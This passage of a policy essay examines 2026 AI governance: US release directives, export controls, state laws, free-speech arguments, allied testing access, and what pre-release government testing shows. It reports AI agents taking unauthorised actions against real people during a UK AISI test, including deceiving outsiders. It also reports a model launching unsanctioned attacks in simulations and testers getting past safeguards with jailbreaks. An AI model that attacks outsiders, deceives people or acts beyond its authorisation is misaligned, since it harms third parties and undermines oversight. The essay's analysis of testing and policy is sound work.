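The UK government knew about the unauthorised actions in AISI's July test because its own staff ran the test. Nolan reports that the institute counted 19 such actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. These are separate from OpenAI's 19 cases. The actions came from a few connected behaviours, including deceiving people outside the test. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. SB 53 would not have required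 a report, because its clause on deception covers only deception of the developer.

If OpenAI had told other testers about its agents' behaviour in May or June, the institute might have added network controls and live monitoring before the test instead of afterwards. Companies could learn from one another in the same way. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems after an outside contractor set up a test incorrectly. The contractor called this the same type of mistake that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. A system that passed on such warnings quickly could prompt every developer to check its own tests.

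California's government now wants to go beyond disclosure. Its recommendations of 18 November include wider incident reporting, state safety standards and mandatory independent testing throughout a model's development (summarised in Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI that designs its own successors.

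Supporters of disclosure can say this shows their plan is working, with evidence first and stronger rules later. But most of the public evidence came from Hugging Face, journalists and companies' voluntary reports, and SB 53 did not require a report of the year's best-known incident. New rules may also come slowly. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January, so a bill passed in 2027 would normally apply from 2028 unless two-thirds of legislators voted for it to start sooner.

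## The case against government control of model releases

Some critics would let developers decide when a model is ready for release, even if officials were good at judging models. Customers would decide whether to rely on the model, and ordinary law would deal with anyone who misused it. For example, breaking into a hospital's network is a crime whichever tool the attacker uses, and the hospital can try to sue the company that made the tool.

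In the United States, the outcome of such a lawsuit would be uncertain. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) found no federal statute on developers' liability for harm from AI. Courts are working out the rules in cases such as Florida's suit against OpenAI over an allegedly "defective product".

Most people who attacked the June directive would accept some government control. The libertarian Garrison Center's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech, AI Firms Should Move* comes closest to rejecting all control, and treats the directive as a plain violation of the Constitution. The R Street Institute opposes mandatory clearance and warns that any administration could now use export controls against a company it dislikes, but it wants "durable and predictable" frameworks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation,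 a digital rights group, concedes that real cyber risks may justify limited rules. Graylin and Rosenwasser reject limits on foreign access to American models but want the government to regulate those models at home.

### Defenders need the same models

Security teams and attackers often ask a model for the same thing. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to repair faulty code, and a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Kahn (2026) writes in *'Fix this code'* that Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who reviewed their report, called this kind of help the most valuable thing a model can do for defence. She predicted that any attempt to block it would only weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic's later fix partly supports her prediction: it worked, but it caused more false alarms during ordinary debugging.

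The open letter against the directive had nearly 150 signatories by 16 June. Its organiser, Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research" (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). His claim was too strong, because Fable 5 returned two weeks later, but after June a developer may well make its next model refuse more security work.

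The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that Chinese models were "only months behind", as quoted in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (Ortutay, 2026). They also called it dangerous to take the best tools from defenders. These claims are in tension, because defenders lose little when one model disappears if others are nearly as good. But attackers lose just as little, so the shutdown did some harm and had hardly any benefit.

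In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gives figures on what defenders gain. He says the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in a single release after Mythos Preview found them. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had patched 97 of them.

These figures also support the case for government control. Mozilla fixed its bugs while Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview to selected organisations, so defenders can benefit from a model before its general release. Only about 6% of the reported flaws had patches. Most of the unpatched flaws were not working attacks, but an attacker with the same model could look for the dangerous ones while volunteers were still sorting through the reports. Krikorian himself thinks there are too few people to assess and repair flaws,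 and a wider release doesn't supply more.

Edgard Capdevielle, head of the security firm Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers. That is true of attackers who have downloaded a model's weights, but less true of criminals who need an account that the developer can close.

The main reply to all these critics, made by supporters of legislation, is that much of the harm falls on third parties. That is a good reason for the state to have some say, but it doesn't justify the June directive, which took the models away from defenders even though, according to Anthropic's tests, weaker public models could do the same work.

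The defenders' argument against blocking a release would be much weaker if the model could carry out attacks that no other model could, because blocking it would deny attackers something they could not get elsewhere. Officials could still give the model to selected defenders, although how much those defenders would achieve with a head start is a separate question.

### Review may favour large companies

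Much of the cost of preparing for a government review doesn't depend on the size of the company. Suppose secure storage, access records and staff for one review cost $2 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company earning $1 billion and 20% for one earning $10 million.

Large companies may also help shape the process. Smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent when the White House previewed its unpublished August framework. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that this secrecy benefits the biggest developers, who can prepare for rules their competitors have not read.

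Open-weight developers worry that customers will favor models that officials have reviewed. The framework reportedly leaves their models out, which spares them the work of a review but gives them none to show customers. A bank choosing between two models might prefer the one that officials have examined, even if the other is just as safe. This is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that customers choose this way.

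Officials can also affect competition by choosing trusted partners. A security company that gets a new model weeks before its rivals can offer customers better protection in the meantime. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, warn that officials could use this power to "pick winners and losers", especially if the test for which models are covered is classified. They still think the benefits of voluntary review outweigh its drawbacks.

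The usual answer to the problem of cost is a size threshold. David Sacks, the presidential adviser, secured agreement that Executive Order 14409 would apply only to advanced models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Anthropic's proposal and California's SB 53 go further and use revenue to exempt smaller companies from all or most duties. Such thresholds largely solve the problem by putting most of the burden on the largest companies and almost none on start-ups. They work less well for a small company that trains a very large model, because the FRONTIER Act's basic duties depend only on the amount of computing, but those duties cost much less than continuous assessment.

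A threshold does not address secret rules or favouritism in choosing partners, but publishing the framework and the selection criteria would. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which helped lead the coalition asking for publication, also wants mandatory safety standards, so a person can object to the secrecy and still support review.

The large companies disagree among themselves too. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the voluntary system in May, while Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta joined Sacks in a last-minute push against it. If review simply benefited large companies, more of them would have wanted it.

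### Delay and the lead over China

Sacks's push succeeded at first. President Trump called off the signing of the order's first version on 21 May, about three hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that". That version would have let companies give the government a model up to 90 days before release.

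A 90-day review is a long delay if Chinese models are only months behind, and it could also create a queue. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, noted that companies released six models in a recent three-month period. At that rate, officials would have about six models under review at once if each review took 90 days, and about two if each took 30. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubt that CAISI has the staff for the longer queue.

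The final order allows up to 30 days for review, and Sacks now defends it. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* quotes him calling the change a "game changer" that lets American developers take part "without delaying new model releases". If he is right, a review of that length barely sets them back in the race with China, and the only part of his argument against government control that still applies is the fear that officials will later lengthen the review or make it compulsory.

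Delaying a release also shortens a technical lead by less than the length of the delay. While officials test one model, the company can train the next, and foreign competitors cannot copy the unreleased model through distillation. The company does lose revenue and user feedback, and it loses more with each extra month. If officials also restricted the company's own use of the model during review, as one reading of the August framework suggests, research would slow too.

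Graylin and Rosenwasser dispute the assumption that China will not regulate its own developers. A company in China must pass a security assessment and file its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering a public service, and more than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. Beijing also discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chips to build up domestic suppliers, although the H200s outperform the Chinese chips available to them. A government that put AI progress above every other goal would have let them buy the H200s.

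The filing system also controls political content, so it doesn't prove that Chinese officials look for the dangers that worry US officials. But it does show that developers can release models quickly under compulsory review, which is enough to rebut the claim that any such review would give China the lead.

Export limits may do more damage to American competitiveness. The R Street Institute calls the June directive an "effective advertisement" for other countries to build their own AI or find other partners. The day after the directive, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 with a promise of borderless access, and Japan's Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

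It is less clear how many customers the directive drove away. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 before the directive. Graylin and Rosenwasser also point out that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. Most of that period came before June, and low prices probably explain much of the growth. Foreign customers already had several reasons to switch before the directive gave them another.

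Competition with China is therefore a strong reason to oppose long reviews and sudden bans on foreign access, but a weak reason to oppose a short review with a fixed deadline.

### Encryption and the claim that code is speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially wary of prior restraints, in which the government forbids speech or requires permission for it before it is published. If releasing a model is a form of speech, a law that requires government approval before release could be a prior restraint.

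This argument comes from a fight in the 1990s over encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American export law listed strong encryption software alongside weapons and required a licence to send it abroad. In 1995 the cryptographer Adam Back printed three lines of encryption code on a T-shirt, with a notice that the shirt was a munition, and encouraged people to wear it across the border.

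Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle as a paper and as source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department refused permission for both, and he sued. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled for him, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The panel gave no opinion on object code, the version that a computer runs.

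*Bernstein* has no legal force today. According to Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), the court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government settled before the rehearing. The Garrison Center relies on the withdrawn ruling to argue that the June directive was plainly unconstitutional.

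*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a stronger precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code online to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it also held that the government could regulate what the code does if the rule met a moderately demanding test, and it sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the export rules met that test. The government relaxed those rules in 2000, so the encryption dispute ended without a binding appeals ruling that the rules were unconstitutional.

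A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit accepted that programmers can communicate through code, including object code. It still upheld a ban on posting software that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the ban targeted what the software did.

The newest appeals ruling is less favourable to developers. It concerns New Jersey's restrictions on files for 3D-printing guns. Judge Krause wrote in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) that the First Amendment can cover code but does not cover "purely functional code". Courts in the Third Circuit must now consider the kind of code, who is communicating with whom, and for what purpose. Krause added that laws against spreading computer viruses or ransomware do not automatically violate the First Amendment. The publisher, Defense Distributed, lost because its complaint lacked the facts to show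 that its files expressed anything.

### Weights and access through a server

A cryptographer can read three lines of code on a T-shirt, but even a specialist learns almost nothing from reading the billions of numbers that make up a frontier model's weights. Rozenshtein therefore compares weights to object code, because people use them to make a computer do something and rarely to communicate with one another. He reaches this conclusion even though he generally supports open models.

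Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, agree about weights but think the First Amendment probably protects the training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss. Both work for organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and they favour government approval of releases.

Some releases of weights have a better claim to protection than others. A university group that publishes a small model for other researchers to study is communicating with its peers, while a company that publishes weights for customers to run is mostly distributing a product. The university's release is close to what Bernstein wanted to do. Under the Third Circuit's approach, a court could treat the two releases differently.

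Access through a server is even further from the encryption cases, because the user never receives the model's code or weights, only its answers. A challenge would have to rest on the user's own rights, where the critics have a better argument. Rozenshtein notes that the government could not simply ban a video game, even though the object code that runs it isn't speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model as their own speech. The Supreme Court has also long recognised a right to receive information. EFF argues on similar grounds that free expression requires access to these tools.

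These rights would not make every restriction illegal. Mark and Scher explain that the outcome depends partly on what officials are trying to control:

- If a rule is aimed at what a model can do, whatever ideas it expresses, the government must show that the rule is substantially related to an important interest. Preventing cyberattacks would very likely qualify.
- If a rule is aimed at particular content, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This is hard but possible. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving even peaceful legal training to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

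The government would face a much harder test if it tried to stop researchers from publishing papers about AI. It would have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, the standard it failed to meet when it tried to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers in 1971. A judge blocked a magazine article on the design of the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped that case after a newspaper published similar information.

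Mark and Scher list four safeguards that a licensing scheme needs if it restricts speech: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The June directive set no standard for granting a licence and left Anthropic to seek permission. The FRONTIER Act does better on standards, deadlines and written reasons, and a company could challenge even a provisional order on First Amendment grounds.

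The claim that code is speech therefore fails as an argument against all control of releases. But it does give courts a reason to reject a scheme that lets officials refuse a release without stating a standard, at least where the refusal restricts what people can say or read.

EFF also makes a First Amendment argument that doesn't depend on the nature of code. The government may not punish a company for its public statements. EFF says the Pentagon did so when it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A court temporarily blocked those sanctions. To use the same argument against the June directive, Anthropic would need evidence that officials issued it to punish the company for its public statements, and Sacks denies that this was the motive.

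The Supreme Court has never decided when code counts as speech. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked it to settle whether the First Amendment covers any code that communicates something, or only code that shows further signs of expression. According to *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026), the Court told New Jersey to respond, a step it normally takes before agreeing to hear a case. Even a win for Defense Distributed might not protect model weights, because a court could still find that a list of numbers nobody can read communicates nothing.

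## What governments outside the United States want

Most countries have no leading AI developer. Their banks, hospitals and ministries use closed models that American companies run under American law. Their governments want to keep access to these models, to test new ones before release, and to be warned if access is about to stop.

They can compel very little of this. A European regulator can fine Anthropic for how it behaves in Europe, but it cannot make the company serve European customers after an American official has forbidden it. Anthropic is based in the United States, where breaching the June directive could have brought criminal penalties, so it would follow the American order.

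Foreign interest grew after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Finance ministers and central bankers held crisis meetings about the model (Jones, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, 2026). By mid-May, European governments were asking for access to models like it to run their own security tests (Axios, *AI executive action stalled by infighting*, 2026). The US administration was also involved in deciding such requests, since Anthropic had already sought its approval for a list of new Mythos users, many of them abroad. In July, Constantin wrote that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (*The White House is now deciding who gets access*, 2026).

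### How allies read the June shutdown

The June directive was the first export control aimed at specific AI models, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). French and Indian users lost Fable 5 on the same evening as Americans, but the institutions that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June were American, and organisations in allied capitals such as London and Tokyo had to wait.

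The shutdown alarmed French politicians across the political spectrum. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, collected their reactions in an opinion piece for the privacy association IAPP. Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament who has challenged the EU's data agreement with the United States in court, called the directive a clear case of a "kill switch". Jordan Bardella, on the nationalist right, urged support for the French developer Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the radical left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." The European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, was milder, saying that the episode further illustrated Europe's need for technological sovereignty but that measures should not discriminate against partners.

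Shweta Rajpal Kohli made a similar argument two days after the directive, in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* (2026). Kohli, who heads an alliance of more than 75 Indian start-ups, wrote that a country doesn't control its access to a model it doesn't own. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, wrote that Washington had shown AI access to be "a foreign policy lever" that it can use on its own.

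Christakis accepts that the dependence is real but denies that anyone aimed the directive at Europe. In *The Anthropic episode*, he cites press reports that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, for Americans as well as foreigners. When Anthropic shut both models down for everyone, the government seemed content. An official who wanted to deprive Europe of the models and keep them for Americans would have had reason to object.

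Christakis sees the rule's focus on foreigners as a by-product of the law that officials used. He says export controls were the strongest power they could use immediately, and these controls depend on whether a recipient is a foreign person. No other American law offered an equally quick way to stop Americans from using an American model at home.

He still criticizes the rule because it denied the model to a French or British specialist defending a power grid but did nothing about an American criminal. He also objects that Washington did not consult or notify its allies. But he reminds Europeans that they have long wanted governments to restrict models with unsafe capabilities. He also rejects the claim that Europe is "better off without these models", because European defenders need them to find flaws before attackers do.

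His argument is convincing about 12 June but explains less of what came later. By 26 June the Commerce Department was exempting institutions by name, and it could have listed a German bank or a British hospital just as it listed American companies. Export law no longer forced officials to treat allies differently, yet they started with American institutions. This suggests that allies come second when the US government rations access to a model, though it doesn't show any hostility to Europe.

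### The request to let American agencies test first

Britain had the most to lose from such an order of priority. Leading developers have voluntarily let UK AISI test their models before release, and Bloomberg calls the institute the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* (Olson, 2026) argued in May that Britain was better placed than the United States to oversee AI.

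On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations without first giving it to UK AISI. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the company had left the institute out, and the Financial Times report of the decision raised fears of a growing "protectionist" trend. The Cabinet Office responded that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic, but did not explain why the institute had not received the model. UK AISI did test OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra that week.

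Politico reported on 24 September that the change happened because the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had examined them. The office was one of the two that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

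*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports two reasons the administration official gave for reviewing models first. The government wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners, and the developers were American. The official called the arrangement "our policy with every new frontier model". UK AISI tested Fable 5 before its June launch, so if this was already the policy, it must have allowed a British test once American agencies had finished.

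It is less clear how far the companies complied. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have agreed. OpenAI declined to comment, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, could not get confirmation from either company. The Mythos 5.1 decision came more than three weeks before the Politico report, so either the White House had made its request earlier or Anthropic had held the model back for another reason. Anthropic wrote at the launch that it was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners.

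On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request, and that developers could again give UK AISI unreleased models without defying Washington. The Straits Times carried a Reuters summary of the report in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the White House nor the two companies had responded to the report. According to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, the Telegraph credited the reversal to private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

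British testing had resumed within a month. UK AISI examined a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release on 9 November and published some of the results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

| Model | Release in 2026 | Early access for UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 June | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to American organisations | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tested in the week of release |
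| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | White House asked the companies to wait for American tests |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Yes |

The British test of Mythos 5.2 doesn't show whether American agencies still have to test models first, because the Americans may have finished before the British began. On 13 October, Adam Conner, the critic of "de facto licensing", was still asking whether the unpublished August framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), he lists this among the questions that secrecy has left open.

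### What dependent states can do

Testing agreements are the response that requires the fewest resources. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made them with other governments and with companies, including Google DeepMind in December 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026. Its *Updates on AISI's work* records a May 2026 agreement with Australia's institute to share research findings, and a joint statement with Germany on 30 June. A country with few specialists can learn a lot from such partners.

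But these agreements depend on goodwill. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access, but that did not prevent the request of September 2026. Testers also need more than an ordinary account. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), UK AISI tested versions of the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which only OpenAI could supply. If OpenAI stops cooperating, British testers can use only the public model, with its filters on.

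A large market gives a government more power over a developer's conduct. The European Union's powers under the AI Act help a government that thinks a model is unsafe, but they are almost useless to one that fears losing access to the model, because a ban would cause that loss. Customers could demand a notice period in their contracts, but Anthropic says it had about 90 minutes' warning in June, so it could not have given them more than that.

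Governments can regulate the organisations that use AI more easily than the companies that build it. Butcher reports that Narayan planned to amend Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to tighten critical infrastructure operators' duties to report AI-related security breaches. Officials would then have information that doesn't depend on an American developer. The British government also planned to protect its own departments with frontier AI, which would deepen its dependence on the few companies that make it.

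Kohli proposes sovereign AI, meaning models that a country trains, hosts and governs within its own jurisdiction. Hosting alone would not have helped in June, because the directive required a licence to send either model to any destination. Anthropic could not lawfully have supplied a copy to a data centre in India without one. A country would need to own a model or have a copy that nobody could withdraw.

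Most governments cannot afford to train a frontier model, but they can download an open-weight one. No foreign official can switch off that copy, though the government still needs chips to run it. When UK AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones in the summer of 2026, the leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both came from China and were several months behind the closed ones. A country that relied on them could not be cut off by an American order, but it would depend on Chinese companies to keep publishing new versions. A sensible compromise is to keep an open model ready for essential services and use the best American model while it is available. If access to the American model ended, the open model would do some tasks worse, but services such as hospitals could keep working.

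Governments and developers could also share warnings. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

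Prompt alerts would help countries in the position of Australia, whose government learned of the June breach of its Medicare portal only in September. But the Paris Call sets no deadline for alerts, so a company could take just as long and still keep its promise. An alert about an incident also doesn't warn anyone that the US government is about to cut off access to a model. Only the US government could promise that warning, and it did not join the Call.

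Britain hopes to make more progress through the G20 group of large economies when it holds the presidency in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the United Nations that he would use the presidency to seek common safety standards. He will need the agreement of President Trump, who thinks American developers should largely regulate themselves.

### China's hold over its own developers

The Chinese government has far more legal power over developers than Britain or India, because its leading companies are based in the country. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and filing before the public launch of any service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most chatbots. A company files through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, and regulators can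 order it to suspend a service that breaks the rules.

The assessment mostly concerns what a model says. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), a document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, lists 31 risks, including content that undermines state power, discrimination and violations of privacy. It set out tests with numerical pass marks:

- The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
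- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of harmless questions, so a company can't pass by making the model refuse everything.

These tests give officials an early look at every public chatbot, but a model could pass them all and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

The Interim Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering it to that public. Under this wording, a company that only published weights for foreign users would not need to file. Most large developers also run a chatbot in China, so the authorities still have leverage over them.

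China has a separate law for exports. The Ministry of Commerce keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not send abroad or may send only with a licence. In 2020 the government added algorithms that recommend personalised content, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. It could add more kinds of AI. Neither the filing rules nor the catalogue stopped Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.2 in June 2026 or Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3 in July. If the government later restricted such releases, it could stop only new versions.

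Foreign testers also do not need permission to study a model with open weights. In July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Britain can study such a model without the Chinese government's consent, but to study an unreleased Claude model it needs the cooperation of an American company and, in practice, the US government. However, testers usually start work on an open model after its release, when it is too late to keep it from the public.

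### Whether one government can look first

Defenders of the American position can point out that giving American agencies the first look at a model need not exclude other governments. The American and British governments both tested Fable 5 before its launch. In late 2024 their institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, so neither had to wait for the other. Testing in sequence can also work if the schedule leaves enough time for both. If American agencies used 20 days of a 30-day review, British testers would still have ten days before the first outside partners received the model.

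American officials also have a reason to limit the number of early testers. A model or a list of unpatched flaws could leak from any of them, and a test can go wrong, as UK AISI's did in July when models acted against real people and organisations. UK AISI has since strengthened its test systems. The official who defended the September request did not mention these risks.

Allies can answer that the American review was designed to protect American systems. British hospitals run much of the same software, and if a model came out before British officials had examined it, those officials would be looking for flaws in that software at the same time as attackers. Waiting does little harm while only the developer and the agencies have the model. It becomes harmful if it lasts past the release, or if American defenders get the model and allied ones don't, as happened with Mythos 5.1.

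American results are also a poor substitute for British ones. The test under Executive Order 14409 is classified and measures only cyber capability, whereas UK AISI also studies whether models deceive people, evade monitoring or sabotage research. An ally that received only the American results would learn little about loss of control. If every government insisted on testing its own companies' models first, testers would see foreign models later.

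The two aims are compatible if allied testers receive the same version as American testers, early enough to report problems before release. Joint testing comes closest to this, and the two institutes have done it before. The October reversal made joint testing possible again but did not guarantee it. The administration had restricted British access with an informal request, and it could make another before the next model.

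## Does testing before release find the dangers that matter?

Whether Britain or the United States tests a model first matters only if the tests reveal something useful. So far, government testers have been good at showing what a model can do, but less successful at showing that its safeguards will hold or that it will behave well once people are using it.

### What a government test consists of

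Testers do three kinds of work, and they can't do all of it on one version of the model.

| Test | What the testers do | Access they need |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tasks | Set problems with a checkable answer, from exam questions to breaking into a simulated company network | A nearly finished version with safeguards off, plus software tools and computing power |
| Attempts to break safeguards | Try to get dangerous help from the model, as a malicious customer would | The version customers will get, with filters on, and permission to keep attacking it |
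| Behaviour with safeguards removed | Give the model chances to cheat, deceive or attack outsiders, and record what it tries | A version without filters and, ideally, the reasoning it writes before acting |

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test of the third kind, in which the institute switched off the model's cyber filters to see what it would attempt.

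Developers don't always give testers everything they could use. In its 2025 tests of models working as coding assistants, UK AISI could read the Claude models' full reasoning but not GPT-5's. Private reviewers may see even less. METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review, though it did neither.

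Testers also need the version that users will get. Some early tests of Claude Mythos Preview used an internal snapshot that was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger, according to the research group Epoch AI. Officials who had reviewed only the snapshot would have underestimated the version that partners received.

### What testers have found

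UK AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in the two years to December 2025. Its simpler cyber tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. Harder tests use a cyber range, a simulated network where the model must carry out a whole attack in many steps.

In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported continued progress on the exercises and a significant improvement on the ranges. A month later, the institute tested a newer version of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version completed one range in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had solved before, in three of ten.

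The institute then built a harder range, Zero Energy. Its designers reviewed the network's security and did not plant a way in, so a model had to find a weakness they had missed. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both did so. The institute published the results on 1 December, three months after GPT-6 Astra's release. It cautioned in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* that the results do not show what the models do with safeguards on.

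A model that breaks into a network during testing has the skill to do so, but one that fails might still succeed with more attempts or better tools. The software that lets a model search, run code and try again is called scaffolding. The trade association techUK, summarising UK AISI's 2025 trends report, notes that scaffolding remains a key factor in advancing frontier AI. Customers can improve scaffolding after release without changing the model's weights, so a model can gain abilities that no tester saw.

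CAISI also measures how far one model lags behind another. To evaluate the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, it adapted item response theory, a method developed for scoring psychological tests and exams. The method estimates a model's overall ability from which tasks it solves and how hard they are. In July, CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, was about level with GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, so GLM-5.2 was roughly six months behind at release. But anyone can download these two models, so the reports provide little evidence of what officials gain by seeing a model early.

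UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra is better evidence on that point. Before the model's release, the institute checked whether it would attack outsiders when told only to complete a cyber exercise. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing real was at risk. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Before the launch, then, testers had a specific warning about a danger that had already caused real incidents that summer. OpenAI released the model on 3 September anyway, and the institute published its finding on 28 September.

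Testing has probably helped to improve safeguards. UK AISI's specialists needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in the next, about 40 times as long. The institute shares its findings with developers, who use them to strengthen their safeguards, so fixing flaws that testers found before launch probably explains some of the improvement. Testing's contribution is hard to estimate because the companies' own teams work on the same safeguards. The institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

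Simple safeguard tests can also show large differences between companies. The research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that less than $300 was enough to get past the safeguards of either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the same tests. In 30 days, a government review could easily find a weakness that costs so little to exploit.

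### Why finding no jailbreak proves little

In June, Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly by saying that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak. That result guarantees little, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose testers spend 3,000 hours on a model without finding a universal jailbreak, and each hour has the same small chance *p* of finding one. The chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is (1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup>, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 1 in 1,000. The testers can therefore be 95% confident only that *p* is below about 1 in 1,000.

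After testing, the company releases the model to hundreds of millions of people. If 2,000 of them each spend ten hours attacking it in the first month, they put in 20,000 hours.

| Chance of success per hour | Testers find nothing in 3,000 hours | Outsiders find at least one jailbreak in 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 18% |
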